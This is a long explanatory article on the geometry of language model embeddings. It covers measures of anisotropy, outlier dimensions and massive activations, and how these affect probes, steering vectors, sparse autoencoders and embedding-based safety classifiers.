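# The geometry of language model embeddings and its effect on interpretability and safety tools

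## Where a language model's vectors come from and which tools read them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and uses one to represent each piece of the text. A vector of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. The geometry of the model's embeddings consists of the distances between these points, the angles between the vectors, and the directions in which the points spread. The spread is uneven, since many of the vectors point in similar directions and a few directions can account for much of the variation.

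Some tools work directly on a language model's vectors. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model computes internally, use these tools to locate concepts, and safety engineers use them to catch misuse. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the detectors that Google now runs inside its Gemini model to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. These tools turn vectors into a score or a change in behaviour, so oddities in how the vectors are arranged carry over into the result.

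### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict one token (a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary) at a time. Suppose such a model has to continue the text "The cat sat". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for Llama, a family of openly available models from Meta whose design influenced many later ones.

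A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, here "The", "cat" and "sat". The model then looks up each token's vector, called the token embedding, in a table. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical vocabulary sizes of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and typical vector lengths of 768 to 8,192 numbers. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The token embedding for "sat" is the same in every text, so it does not yet reflect that "cat" came before it.

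The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block lets each position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for one token position at one layer, and F is the block's computation. RMSNorm divides h by its length and multiplies the result by √d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the update depends only on the direction of h. Llama 2 7B repeats this step 64 times.

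Because every step is an addition, the hidden state at any depth equals the token embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one block adds stays in the sum until another block cancels it. This is how massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, persist through most of the network. Attention at each position can use only that token and earlier ones, so in "the cat sat", "sat" can draw on "cat" but not the reverse. Only the last position has access to the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state there.

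After the last block, the model normalises the hidden state once more and takes its dot product with each vector in a second table, which holds one unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it serves as that token's score, or logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

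A model with two dimensions and three candidate tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Let the vector for "sat" start at (1, 2). An attention block adds (2, 0) and a feed-forward block adds (0, 2), so the final hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5. Normalising gives √2 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.85, 1.13). If the unembeddings of "on", "quietly" and "the" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1), their scores are 1.98, 0.85 and −1.13, and their probabilities are 73%, 24% and 3%.

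### Angles, averages and spread

A dot product grows with the lengths of the two vectors as well as with their alignment. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling one of them doubles the dot product but doesn't change the cosine.

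To describe a whole set of vectors, we need two more quantities, the mean vector and the covariance matrix. For example, the vectors (12, 1), (12, −1), (8, 1) and (8, −1) all point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of (12, 1) and (12, −1) is 0.99, and the cosine of (12, 1) and (8, −1) is 0.98. The mean vector, which averages each coordinate over the set, is (10, 0), and it accounts for most of each vector's length. Mean-centring subtracts it from each vector and leaves (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The cosine of the first pair is now 0.6, and the cosine of the second is −1, which means those two vectors lie in exactly opposite directions from the mean.

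The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each centred coordinate, here 4 and 1, and the other entries hold the average products of different centred coordinates, here 0. The covariance spectrum lists the matrix's eigenvalues from largest to smallest. These are the variances along the principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which the data are uncorrelated. In this example the principal directions are the coordinate axes, so the spectrum is 4, 1. Rotating the points by 45 degrees changes the diagonal entries to 2.5 and the off-diagonal entries to 1.5, but the spectrum stays 4, 1.

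After centring, whitening divides the component along each principal direction by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The four vectors become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the covariance matrix becomes the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The pair whose cosine began at 0.99 and fell to 0.6 with centring now has a cosine of 0, although the underlying texts have not changed.

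Whitening amplifies noise along with signal in low-variance directions. For example, it multiplies values along a direction with a variance of 0.0001 by 100. It also needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which has more than eight million distinct entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. With fewer than 4,097 samples, the estimated variance is zero in some directions.

Anisotropy means that vectors use directions unevenly. The term covers both the shared mean direction and the unequal variance in the example. Centring removes the shared mean but not the unequal variance. Average cosine, a common measure of anisotropy, responds strongly to the shared mean, so *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) centres the token embeddings of the six large models it examines before taking any cosines.

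A model's behaviour does not determine the cosines between its hidden states. Its next-token probabilities depend only on dot products between the normalised final hidden state and the unembeddings. If the first coordinate of every normalised final state is doubled and the first coordinate of every unembedding is halved, these dot products stay the same. But two states at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, move to (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6, so a high cosine on its own is weak evidence that the model treats two texts alike.

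### Four things called "embeddings"

Papers use the word for four different objects:

- Input token embeddings: the entries of the first table, one fixed vector per vocabulary token.
- Hidden states: one vector per token position per layer, which depends on the text up to that position.
- Unembeddings: the entries of the last table, again one fixed vector per vocabulary token.
- Pooled text embeddings: one vector for a whole text, computed from the hidden states of its tokens.

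Even interpretability researchers use the word "embedding" loosely. Elhage and colleagues note that hidden states are often called "embeddings", and *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses "final-layer embedding" for the hidden state at the final layer. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) uses "embeddings" for the vectors used to score the output. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a harm detector that classifies "the embedding" of a prompt, meaning the final-layer hidden state of its last token.

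The last table, the unembedding, should not just undo the first, the embedding. Elhage and colleagues explain why using a model that has only these two tables and no layers. To predict well, the model has to map each token to its likely successor, such as "Barack" to "Obama". If the unembedding just undid the embedding, the model would return "Barack" when given "Barack".

A token's input embedding and unembedding can differ substantially when a model stores them in separate tables. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared the two vectors of each token in a version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, that keeps separate tables. The mean cosine was 0.012. Different coordinate systems alone could have produced this low value, so they fitted the best linear map from one table to the other. The cosine rose to 0.574, still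 well short of a match. Other models save memory by using a single table for both jobs, which is called weight tying. The shared table of a tied OLMo-1B resembled the separate model's unembeddings (0.719 after a linear map) more than its input embeddings (0.525). The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, which makes the comparison less clear, but GPT-Neo and Pythia, a tied and an untied model trained on the same data, gave the same ordering. Within the Qwen3 family, models up to 4 billion parameters tie their tables and those from 8 billion up do not, so what "Qwen3's embedding matrix" refers to depends on the model's size.

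Hidden states can differ from both embedding tables. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and computed the effective rank of their vectors, which counts the directions a set of vectors substantially uses. Batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) strongly affected the effective rank of the unembeddings but barely changed that of the final hidden states, and the two ranks showed little correlation. The largest model had 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables, so the result may not hold for models a thousand times bigger. It is still a reason not to infer one rank from the other by default. Guha uses input embeddings to estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions a model can hold, and calls the extension to hidden states a hypothesis.

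Pooled text embeddings also differ in how they are pooled and trained. Averaging is the simplest way to pool, but with fixed vectors it loses word order. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) points out that "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" get the same average. Averaging hidden states loses less information, because they already depend on context. For decoder-only models, the last token's hidden state can be used instead, but *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes that without further training this vector is geared more to predicting the next token than to summarising the text. Dedicated embedding models therefore get a further round of contrastive training, which *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard method. This training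 pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart, which tends to spread out vectors that began in a narrow region.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) show how much these choices matter in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts and computed IsoScore, which runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the covariance matrix approaches a multiple of the identity. For BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, the hidden state of a special marker token scored 0.019 and the average over all tokens scored 0.097. For the embedding model SFR-Embedding-2, putting classification instructions in front of the texts gave 0.008, while putting search query instructions in front of the same texts gave 0.112 with the same weights.

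### What the tools do with the vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to detect a property, such as whether a prompt seeks help with an attack. It learns a weight vector w, computes w · h for each token's hidden state h, combines the results (often by averaging them) and raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds a chosen threshold. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states.

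A steering vector v changes a model's behavior. While the model runs, an engineer replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few directions out of a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction matches a recognisable concept. Guha recounts the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying such directions changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

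An embedding-based safety classifier takes a pooled text embedding and labels the text harmful or harmless. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) screens prompts this way, using vectors from BGE, a ready-made text embedding model.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt. If all four scores fell by 0.5, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a detector that flags prompts scoring 0.5 or more would flag none of them.

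*Reflex-Guard*'s condition for good classification is that the mean embeddings of harmful and benign prompts are more than some minimum distance apart. But how well the groups separate also depends on the spread within each one. If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the two means are 1 apart, the AUROC is practically 1 when both standard deviations are 0.1, 0.76 when they are 1, and 0.53, barely better than chance, when they are 10.

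The other tools depend on the geometry too. A probe's score is a dot product, so a direction with very large variance can dominate it. A steering vector of fixed length changes a short hidden state proportionally more than a long one. A sparse autoencoder that minimises squared error reduces its loss most by reconstructing the directions that vary most, whether or not they are meaningful. All of these tools rely on distances, angles or variances, which a shared mean, a few oversized coordinates or a lopsided spectrum can distort.

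## How anisotropy is measured

Two common measures of anisotropy can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set of vectors, because one mainly reflects their shared mean direction and the other mainly reflects unequal variance. Results also depend on which tokens a researcher samples, especially whether they include the first token of a sentence.

### Average cosine

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied how much a word's vector changes with its context. To interpret the cosine between the vectors for "dog" in two different sentences, Ethayarajh needed a baseline for each layer, the average cosine between random words. Suppose the cosine for "dog" is 0.95. If random words average 0, the vector for "dog" barely changes with context. If they average 0.99, the two uses of "dog" are less alike than two random words are on average.

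The models were BERT, the 12-layer version of GPT-2, and ELMo, an older recurrent network. Ethayarajh fed them sentences from the SemEval text similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016 and sampled 1,000 word vectors at random for each baseline, without centring the vectors. In GPT-2, the average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. It also tended to be higher in the later layers of BERT and ELMo, though it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which does not use context, had an average near 0. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a "narrow cone".

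A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees between two vectors, and about 39 degrees between each vector and the cone's axis. The word "narrow" therefore describes GPT-2's last layer much better than its middle layers.

A short derivation shows why average cosine responds so strongly to the mean. Write two randomly chosen vectors as x = m + a and y = m + b, where m is the mean of the whole set and a and b are deviations from it. Their dot product is

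x · y = |m|² + m · a + m · b + a · b

The deviations average to zero and are independent of each other, so over many pairs the last three terms vanish and |m|² remains. The average squared length of a vector is |m|² + V, where V is the total variance, summed over all coordinates. If the vectors have similar lengths, then

average cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + V)

A cloud with 100 coordinates, each with variance 1, has a total variance V of 100. If its mean has length 10, the average cosine is 100/200, or 0.5. Moving the cloud so that its mean has length 30 raises the average cosine to 900/1,000, or 0.9, and centring it lowers the average cosine to 0, but the cloud is equally round in all three cases.

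The mean may be concentrated in a few coordinates. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-2's mean vector on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has entries ranging from −32 to 198. The largest entry alone adds about 39,000 to |m|².

The formula contains only the total variance, so it does not measure how evenly that variance is distributed. For example, a cloud with zero mean is close to a line if one coordinate has variance 10,000 and the other 99 have variance 1. Nearly every pair of its vectors has a cosine near 1 or −1, but the positive and negative values cancel, so the average is 0, the same as for a perfectly round cloud.

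Rudman and colleagues concluded that average cosine does not measure isotropy. They define isotropy as having a covariance matrix that is a multiple of the identity, which does not depend on the mean. Ethayarajh instead required the vectors to be spread evenly over all directions from the origin, so a round cloud far from the origin is not isotropic under that definition. Both definitions are useful, because tools that compare raw cosines are affected by the shared mean, while tools that centre their data first are affected only by unequal variance.

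### Participation ratio and effective rank

The covariance spectrum shows the unevenness that average cosine misses. The participation ratio condenses its variances, written λ, into one number:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. It is 100 for the round cloud above, wherever its mean lies. For the near-line it is 10,099² / 100,000,099, or about 1.02.

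For centred vectors of similar length, the average squared cosine is roughly the reciprocal of the participation ratio (1/PR). Squaring each cosine before averaging stops positive and negative values from cancelling.

Effective rank uses entropy instead. It divides each variance by the total to get shares p that sum to 1, then computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Effective rank also equals k for k equal variances, but it gives more weight to small variances. The near-line has an effective rank of 1.1. Some researchers compute the shares from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, rather than from variances. This raises the near-line's effective rank to 19.7, so two papers can report very different effective ranks for identical data.

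Centring matters here too, because the singular values of the raw vectors include the mean as if it were a direction of variation. For the round cloud with a mean of length 30, skipping this step lowers the participation ratio from 100 to 1.23.

### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues compute IsoScore in six steps. The four centred vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), whose spectrum is 4, 1, are enough to show the calculation:

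1. Rotate the data onto its principal directions and list the variances. Here the list is (4, 1), with n = 2 dimensions.
2. Rescale that list, treated as a vector, to length √n. This gives (1.37, 0.34).
3. Measure its distance from (1, 1), the list that a perfectly even cloud would have. The distance is 0.755.
4. Divide by √(2(n − √n)), the largest distance possible, to get the isotropy defect δ. Here δ is 0.70.
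5. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions in use, k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n. Here k is 1.47.
6. Rescale so that one dimension scores 0 and n dimensions score 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(n − 1). The result is 0.47.

Most of this simplifies. The squared distance in step 3 equals 2n − 2√(n × PR), and substituting that into the later steps gives k = PR exactly. In the example, PR is 25/17, which is also 1.47. So

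IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (n − 1)

IsoScore is the participation ratio, rescaled using the number of dimensions in the embedding space. The two measures give the same ranking for sets of embeddings with the same number of dimensions, so reporting both adds no information.

Because of the rescaling, a low IsoScore can still correspond to a large participation ratio. Rudman and colleagues computed IsoScore for every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) on WikiText-2, and every value was below 0.18. These models have 768 dimensions, so an IsoScore of 0.18 would mean a participation ratio of about 139. Tsukagoshi and Sasano's scores of 0.008 and 0.112 for SFR-Embedding-2, which has 4,096 dimensions, correspond to about 34 and 460. GPT and GPT-2 embeddings are much closer to a line. Rudman and colleagues describe these two models as not evenly using even a single dimension,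 which presumably means a participation ratio below 2, since the ratio can't go below 1.

Studies using cosine similarity had found later layers more anisotropic than earlier ones, but Rudman and colleagues found that IsoScore did not fall significantly with depth. Both results would occur if the mean vector grew from layer to layer while the spectrum stayed about equally uneven.

The table lists which changes to a set of vectors affect each measure, assuming that the participation ratio and effective rank are computed on centred data.

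| Change to the vectors | Average cosine | Participation ratio, effective rank | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to all of them | changes | same | same |
| Multiply all of them by one positive number | same | same | same |
| Rotate them about the origin | same | same | same |
| Scale each vector to length 1 | same | changes | changes |
| Stretch one coordinate | changes | changes | changes |
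| Append coordinates that are always 0 | same | same | falls |

Stretching a coordinate of the embeddings changes all of these measures but can leave the model's predictions unchanged, so the measures partly reflect the coordinates the model happens to use.

Rudman and colleagues sampled 250,000 pairs of tokens and found average cosines much closer to 0 than earlier papers had reported. They suggested that the earlier samples, some as small as 1,000 pairs, were too noisy. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the text or in the choice of tokens could produce larger gaps.

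Spectrum measures need more data. For roughly bell-shaped data with a true participation ratio of PR, a sample of N vectors gives a participation ratio of about 1/(1/PR + 1/N). With 5,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions, a perfectly even cloud would get an IsoScore of only about 0.55. The error is small for very uneven clouds, so a true participation ratio of 100 would be measured as 98.

### Clusters that are round inside

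A set of embeddings can have an uneven spectrum because it consists of separate groups. For example, two round clusters might each have variance 1 in all 100 coordinates and be centered at +30 and −30 along one axis. The participation ratio is then 100 inside each cluster but 1.23 for the whole set, because the gap between the clusters accounts for most of the variance.

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (smooth surfaces that may curve) in the hidden states. They argued that contextual embeddings are isotropic locally, which would help explain why models work so well even though most of their vectors seem to point in the same direction.

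Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested the idea with a different measure. For each of the data's main directions u, they summed exp(u · w) over all vectors w, then divided the smallest sum by the largest. A ratio near 1 means the vectors are spread evenly across directions. They ran sentences from a text similarity benchmark through three models, grouped the vectors with k-means (an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres) and centred each group separately. With 20 groups, the ratio rose from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, and from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT. GPT-2's ratio rose from about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to 10⁻⁴⁷, which is still far from 1.

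The GPT-2 result contradicted Cai and colleagues' finding, and Rajaee and Pilehvar traced the conflict to the use of cosine similarity. When they centred each group of GPT-2's vectors and plotted them, the points lay around a line, as in the near-line example. Random pairs on such a line have an average cosine near 0, so the groups looked isotropic by that measure. The ratio's exact power of ten means little, because its exponential makes it depend on the vectors' scale. Halving every GPT-2 vector would change the ratio from 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to around 10⁻⁸⁷ without changing the cloud's shape.

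Grouping can also create local isotropy in data that contain no clusters. Suppose the near-line's long coordinate is spread uniformly, with variance 10,000, and k-means cuts the line into 20 equal pieces. Each piece has a variance of 25 along the line and a participation ratio of about 21, up from 1.02 for the whole line. RoBERTa and BERT's scores rose with the number of groups, which would be expected whether the groups were real clusters or arbitrary pieces. The evidence for local isotropy is stronger where the clusters can be identified independently, for example as punctuation marks or as verbs in one tense, than where it rests on k-means alone.

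### Measurements on current models

*Kronecker Embeddings* measures anisotropy in models' input token embeddings, not their hidden states, before centring. By average cosine, which does not depend on the scale on which a model stores its embeddings, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranks fourth of six. Its mean vector has a length of 21.99, which the paper describes as about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, leaving aside the small SmolLM2-135M, but length does depend on that scale. The last column shows the mean's length relative to a typical vector's, which is the square root of the average cosine by the formula above.

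| Input embedding table | Length of mean | Average cosine | Mean relative to typical vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

If GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings have similar lengths, each has a length of about 98, compared with about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B. The extreme value therefore mostly reflects long vectors and isn't evidence that GPT-OSS-120B's tokens are unusually alike.

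Meyer and Buys (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of anisotropy in hidden states, in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*. They measured every layer of nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, in 30 languages. For each language and layer, they computed the uncentred cosine similarities of 1,000 random token pairs and the IsoScore of 5,000 random tokens, using sentences from the FLORES translation benchmark.

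Average cosine and IsoScore agreed in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B but not in the middle. In the last layer, languages with more web text had lower average cosines (a rank correlation of −0.95) and higher IsoScores (0.85). Halfway through the model, the correlation with cosine was still −0.93, but the correlation with IsoScore was 0.06. At that depth, tokens in languages with more web text shared a direction less strongly, but the amount of text was almost unrelated to how evenly their variance was spread.

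Meyer and Buys also trained the models further on ten African languages, with penalties meant to change the geometry. This tested the link between the two measures more directly and showed that one can change without the other. A penalty on cosine lowered the last-layer average cosine of Qwen3 8B by 0.691, while its IsoScore stayed the same to three decimal places. A penalty on low isotropy raised the IsoScore of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.027 and lowered its average cosine by only 0.049. That IsoScore increase is larger than it looks, because in 4,096 dimensions it adds about 110 to the participation ratio.

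The choice of tokens to compare can affect measured anisotropy as much as the choice of model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last token's hidden state across different prompts, in every layer but the final one. The average cosine similarity was around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for Pythia, and it varied little with depth. Earlier work by Viswanathan and colleagues, which the paper discusses, found that cosine similarity rose through Llama's layers, but that work compared tokens within the same prompt. Such tokens share context, so they can grow more alike even when tokens from different prompts do not.

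The choice of vector can have an even larger effect. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all tokens instead gave 0.453 for the same sentences. At a cosine of 0.9999, each final state still differs from the mean by about 1% of the mean's length, although the paper calls the states indistinguishable in direction. Subtracting the mean would expose that difference, but the cosine alone doesn't show whether it holds anything useful.

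In transformers, the embedding of a text's first token often differs sharply from the rest. In *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026) sorted the tokens of an annotated English corpus by position, length, part of speech and grammatical role, then compared the groups across the layers of BERT and GPT-2. They attribute GPT-2's stronger anisotropy to a compact cluster of sentence-initial tokens.

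A small cluster can have that effect on a spectrum measure. If 5% of the points in the round cloud of 100 coordinates, centred at the origin, are moved 50 units along one axis, the participation ratio falls from 100 to 3.3, while the average cosine rises only to about 0.002. First tokens alone can't explain Ethayarajh's average cosine of 0.6, so later tokens must share a direction too. In ten-token sentences, only 19% of random pairs include a first token, so the average would be 0.19 even if all those pairs had a cosine of 1 and the others averaged 0.

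When hidden states are pooled across tokens, the first token can dominate the measured similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of concepts by averaging the hidden states of their tokens. In an early version, decoder-only models gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any two words, even random ones, because one early token's hidden state was large enough to dominate the average. If that vector has length 1,000 and always points the same way, and two other tokens contribute random vectors of length 10, the pooled cosine is about 0.9998 whatever the words mean. The researchers removed the first position from the average before making their comparisons.

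## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A few extreme values can determine the result of a similarity measurement. Some occur in outlier dimensions, which are coordinates whose mean or variance over many tokens is far larger than that of other coordinates. Others are massive activations, which occur in only a few tokens. *Mind the Spike* (2026) gives the usual criterion for a massive activation as a magnitude of at least 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the typical magnitude. The two categories overlap because a coordinate with enormous values for even a few tokens has a large variance.

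### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to find out which coordinates produce the high average cosines in language models. They define the contribution of coordinate i to the cosine of u and v as

u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

For example, the vectors (10, 1, 2) and (10, 2, −1) have a cosine of 0.95. The three coordinates contribute 0.95, 0.02 and −0.02, so the total comes entirely from the first. Without that coordinate, the vectors are (1, 2) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.

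A coordinate's share of the anisotropy is its average contribution to the cosine similarity over many random pairs, divided by the average cosine. This share is roughly m_i² / |m|², where m is the mean vector, so a coordinate with a large mean gets a large share. If 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13%.

Timkey and van Schijndel examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, a model trained to predict tokens in varying orders. Each model has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector with 768 coordinates. They fed the models 85,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles in inputs of 128 tokens, then sampled 500,000 token pairs. They also included Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, for comparison.

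They also tested whether the top coordinate determines which pairs look similar. They computed each pair's cosine with and without that coordinate and squared the correlation between the two lists. An r² near 1 means that removing the coordinate hardly changes which pairs look most alike, while an r² near 0 means that the cosines with and without it are almost uncorrelated. This test was needed because a coordinate can have a high share without affecting which pairs look similar. If a coordinate equalled 100 for every token, for example, it would push every cosine towards 1, but the remaining differences between pairs would still come from the other coordinates.

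| Model and layer | Average cosine | Top coordinate's share | r² without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 |

In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the other 767 average −0.08. The "narrow cone" in such a layer points almost exactly along one coordinate axis. In BERT's layer 11, one of the 768 coordinates mostly determines how token pairs rank by cosine similarity.

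GPT-2's last layer shows why both tests are necessary. Its top coordinate accounts for three quarters of the average cosine, yet removing it leaves r² at 0.82, and removing the top three lowers it to 0.23. The 0.23 is a little uncertain because the published values for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, which looks like a copying error.

After the top five coordinates were removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates rather than a property of the whole space. Their evidence supports this for the shared-mean sense of anisotropy in four small models from 2018 and 2019, but it doesn't show that the remaining coordinates have equal variance.

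Timkey and van Schijndel's average cosine similarities for GPT-2 were lower than Ethayarajh's both in the last layer (0.885 compared with almost 1) and in the middle of the model (0.46 compared with about 0.6 in layer 8). Differences in sampling may explain this, though neither paper isolates the cause. Ethayarajh used sentences from similarity tasks and excluded words that occurred in fewer than five contexts, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel sampled from all tokens in Wikipedia passages.

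### Large coordinates and the model's predictions

A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without dominating the model's behavior. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and used KL divergence to measure the change in the predicted token probabilities. KL divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

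In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. This mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. A large coordinate can have little effect on predictions if the weights that multiply it are small. Still, zeroing an outlier dimension often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, so these coordinates are not simply noise.

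Much of the information in outlier dimensions concerns position and punctuation. In all four models, these dimensions took distinctive values for the first token of the input, for full stops, or for both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of two inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 whatever the words were, compared with roughly 0.6 for later tokens.

### How a massive activation forms

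Sun and colleagues traced the extreme values of first tokens to a feed-forward computation in Llama 2 7B. A Llama feed-forward block computes two sets of linear projections of the normalised hidden state. It applies the SiLU function to one set, multiplies the result by the other set entry by entry, and maps the products back to the hidden state's coordinates. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost 0.

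For the tokens that develop spikes, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU changes its input very little. The block then multiplies one linear function of h by another, so each output coordinate is a quadratic function of h. In the few coordinates that spike, a single direction s accounts for nearly all of that function:

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)² = λ_k d cos²(s, h)

Here s has length 1, d is the number of dimensions, and λ_k is the gain for output coordinate k. The second form follows because normalisation gives h a length of √d. A vector in a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with s, so its output is about λ_k. With d = 4,096, a vector whose cosine with s is 0.5 produces an output 1,024 times as large. The spiking coordinates have nearly the same s, so they rise together, in proportions fixed by their gains.

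In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the feed-forward block of the second layer (block 4) adds the spike to the hidden state. The spike stays in the residual stream because the blocks between 4 and 62 change those coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which cancels the spike before the model makes its prediction. A researcher who reads a first token's hidden state almost anywhere between blocks 4 and 62 will therefore find the spike.

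First tokens develop massive activations because of their position. When Sun and colleagues put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary tokens at the start of an input, 31,887 of them did so. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and the early maps turn its vector towards s. Something similar can happen to full stops and line breaks, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

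After normalisation, later blocks receive nearly the same vector from different spike tokens. Suppose a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has spikes of 1,500 and 900, and its other coordinates have a typical size of 1. The two spikes make up 99.9% of its squared length. If another token has the same spikes but unrelated values everywhere else, the cosine between the two hidden states is about 0.999. Normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates, where the two tokens differ, from about 1 to about 0.04.

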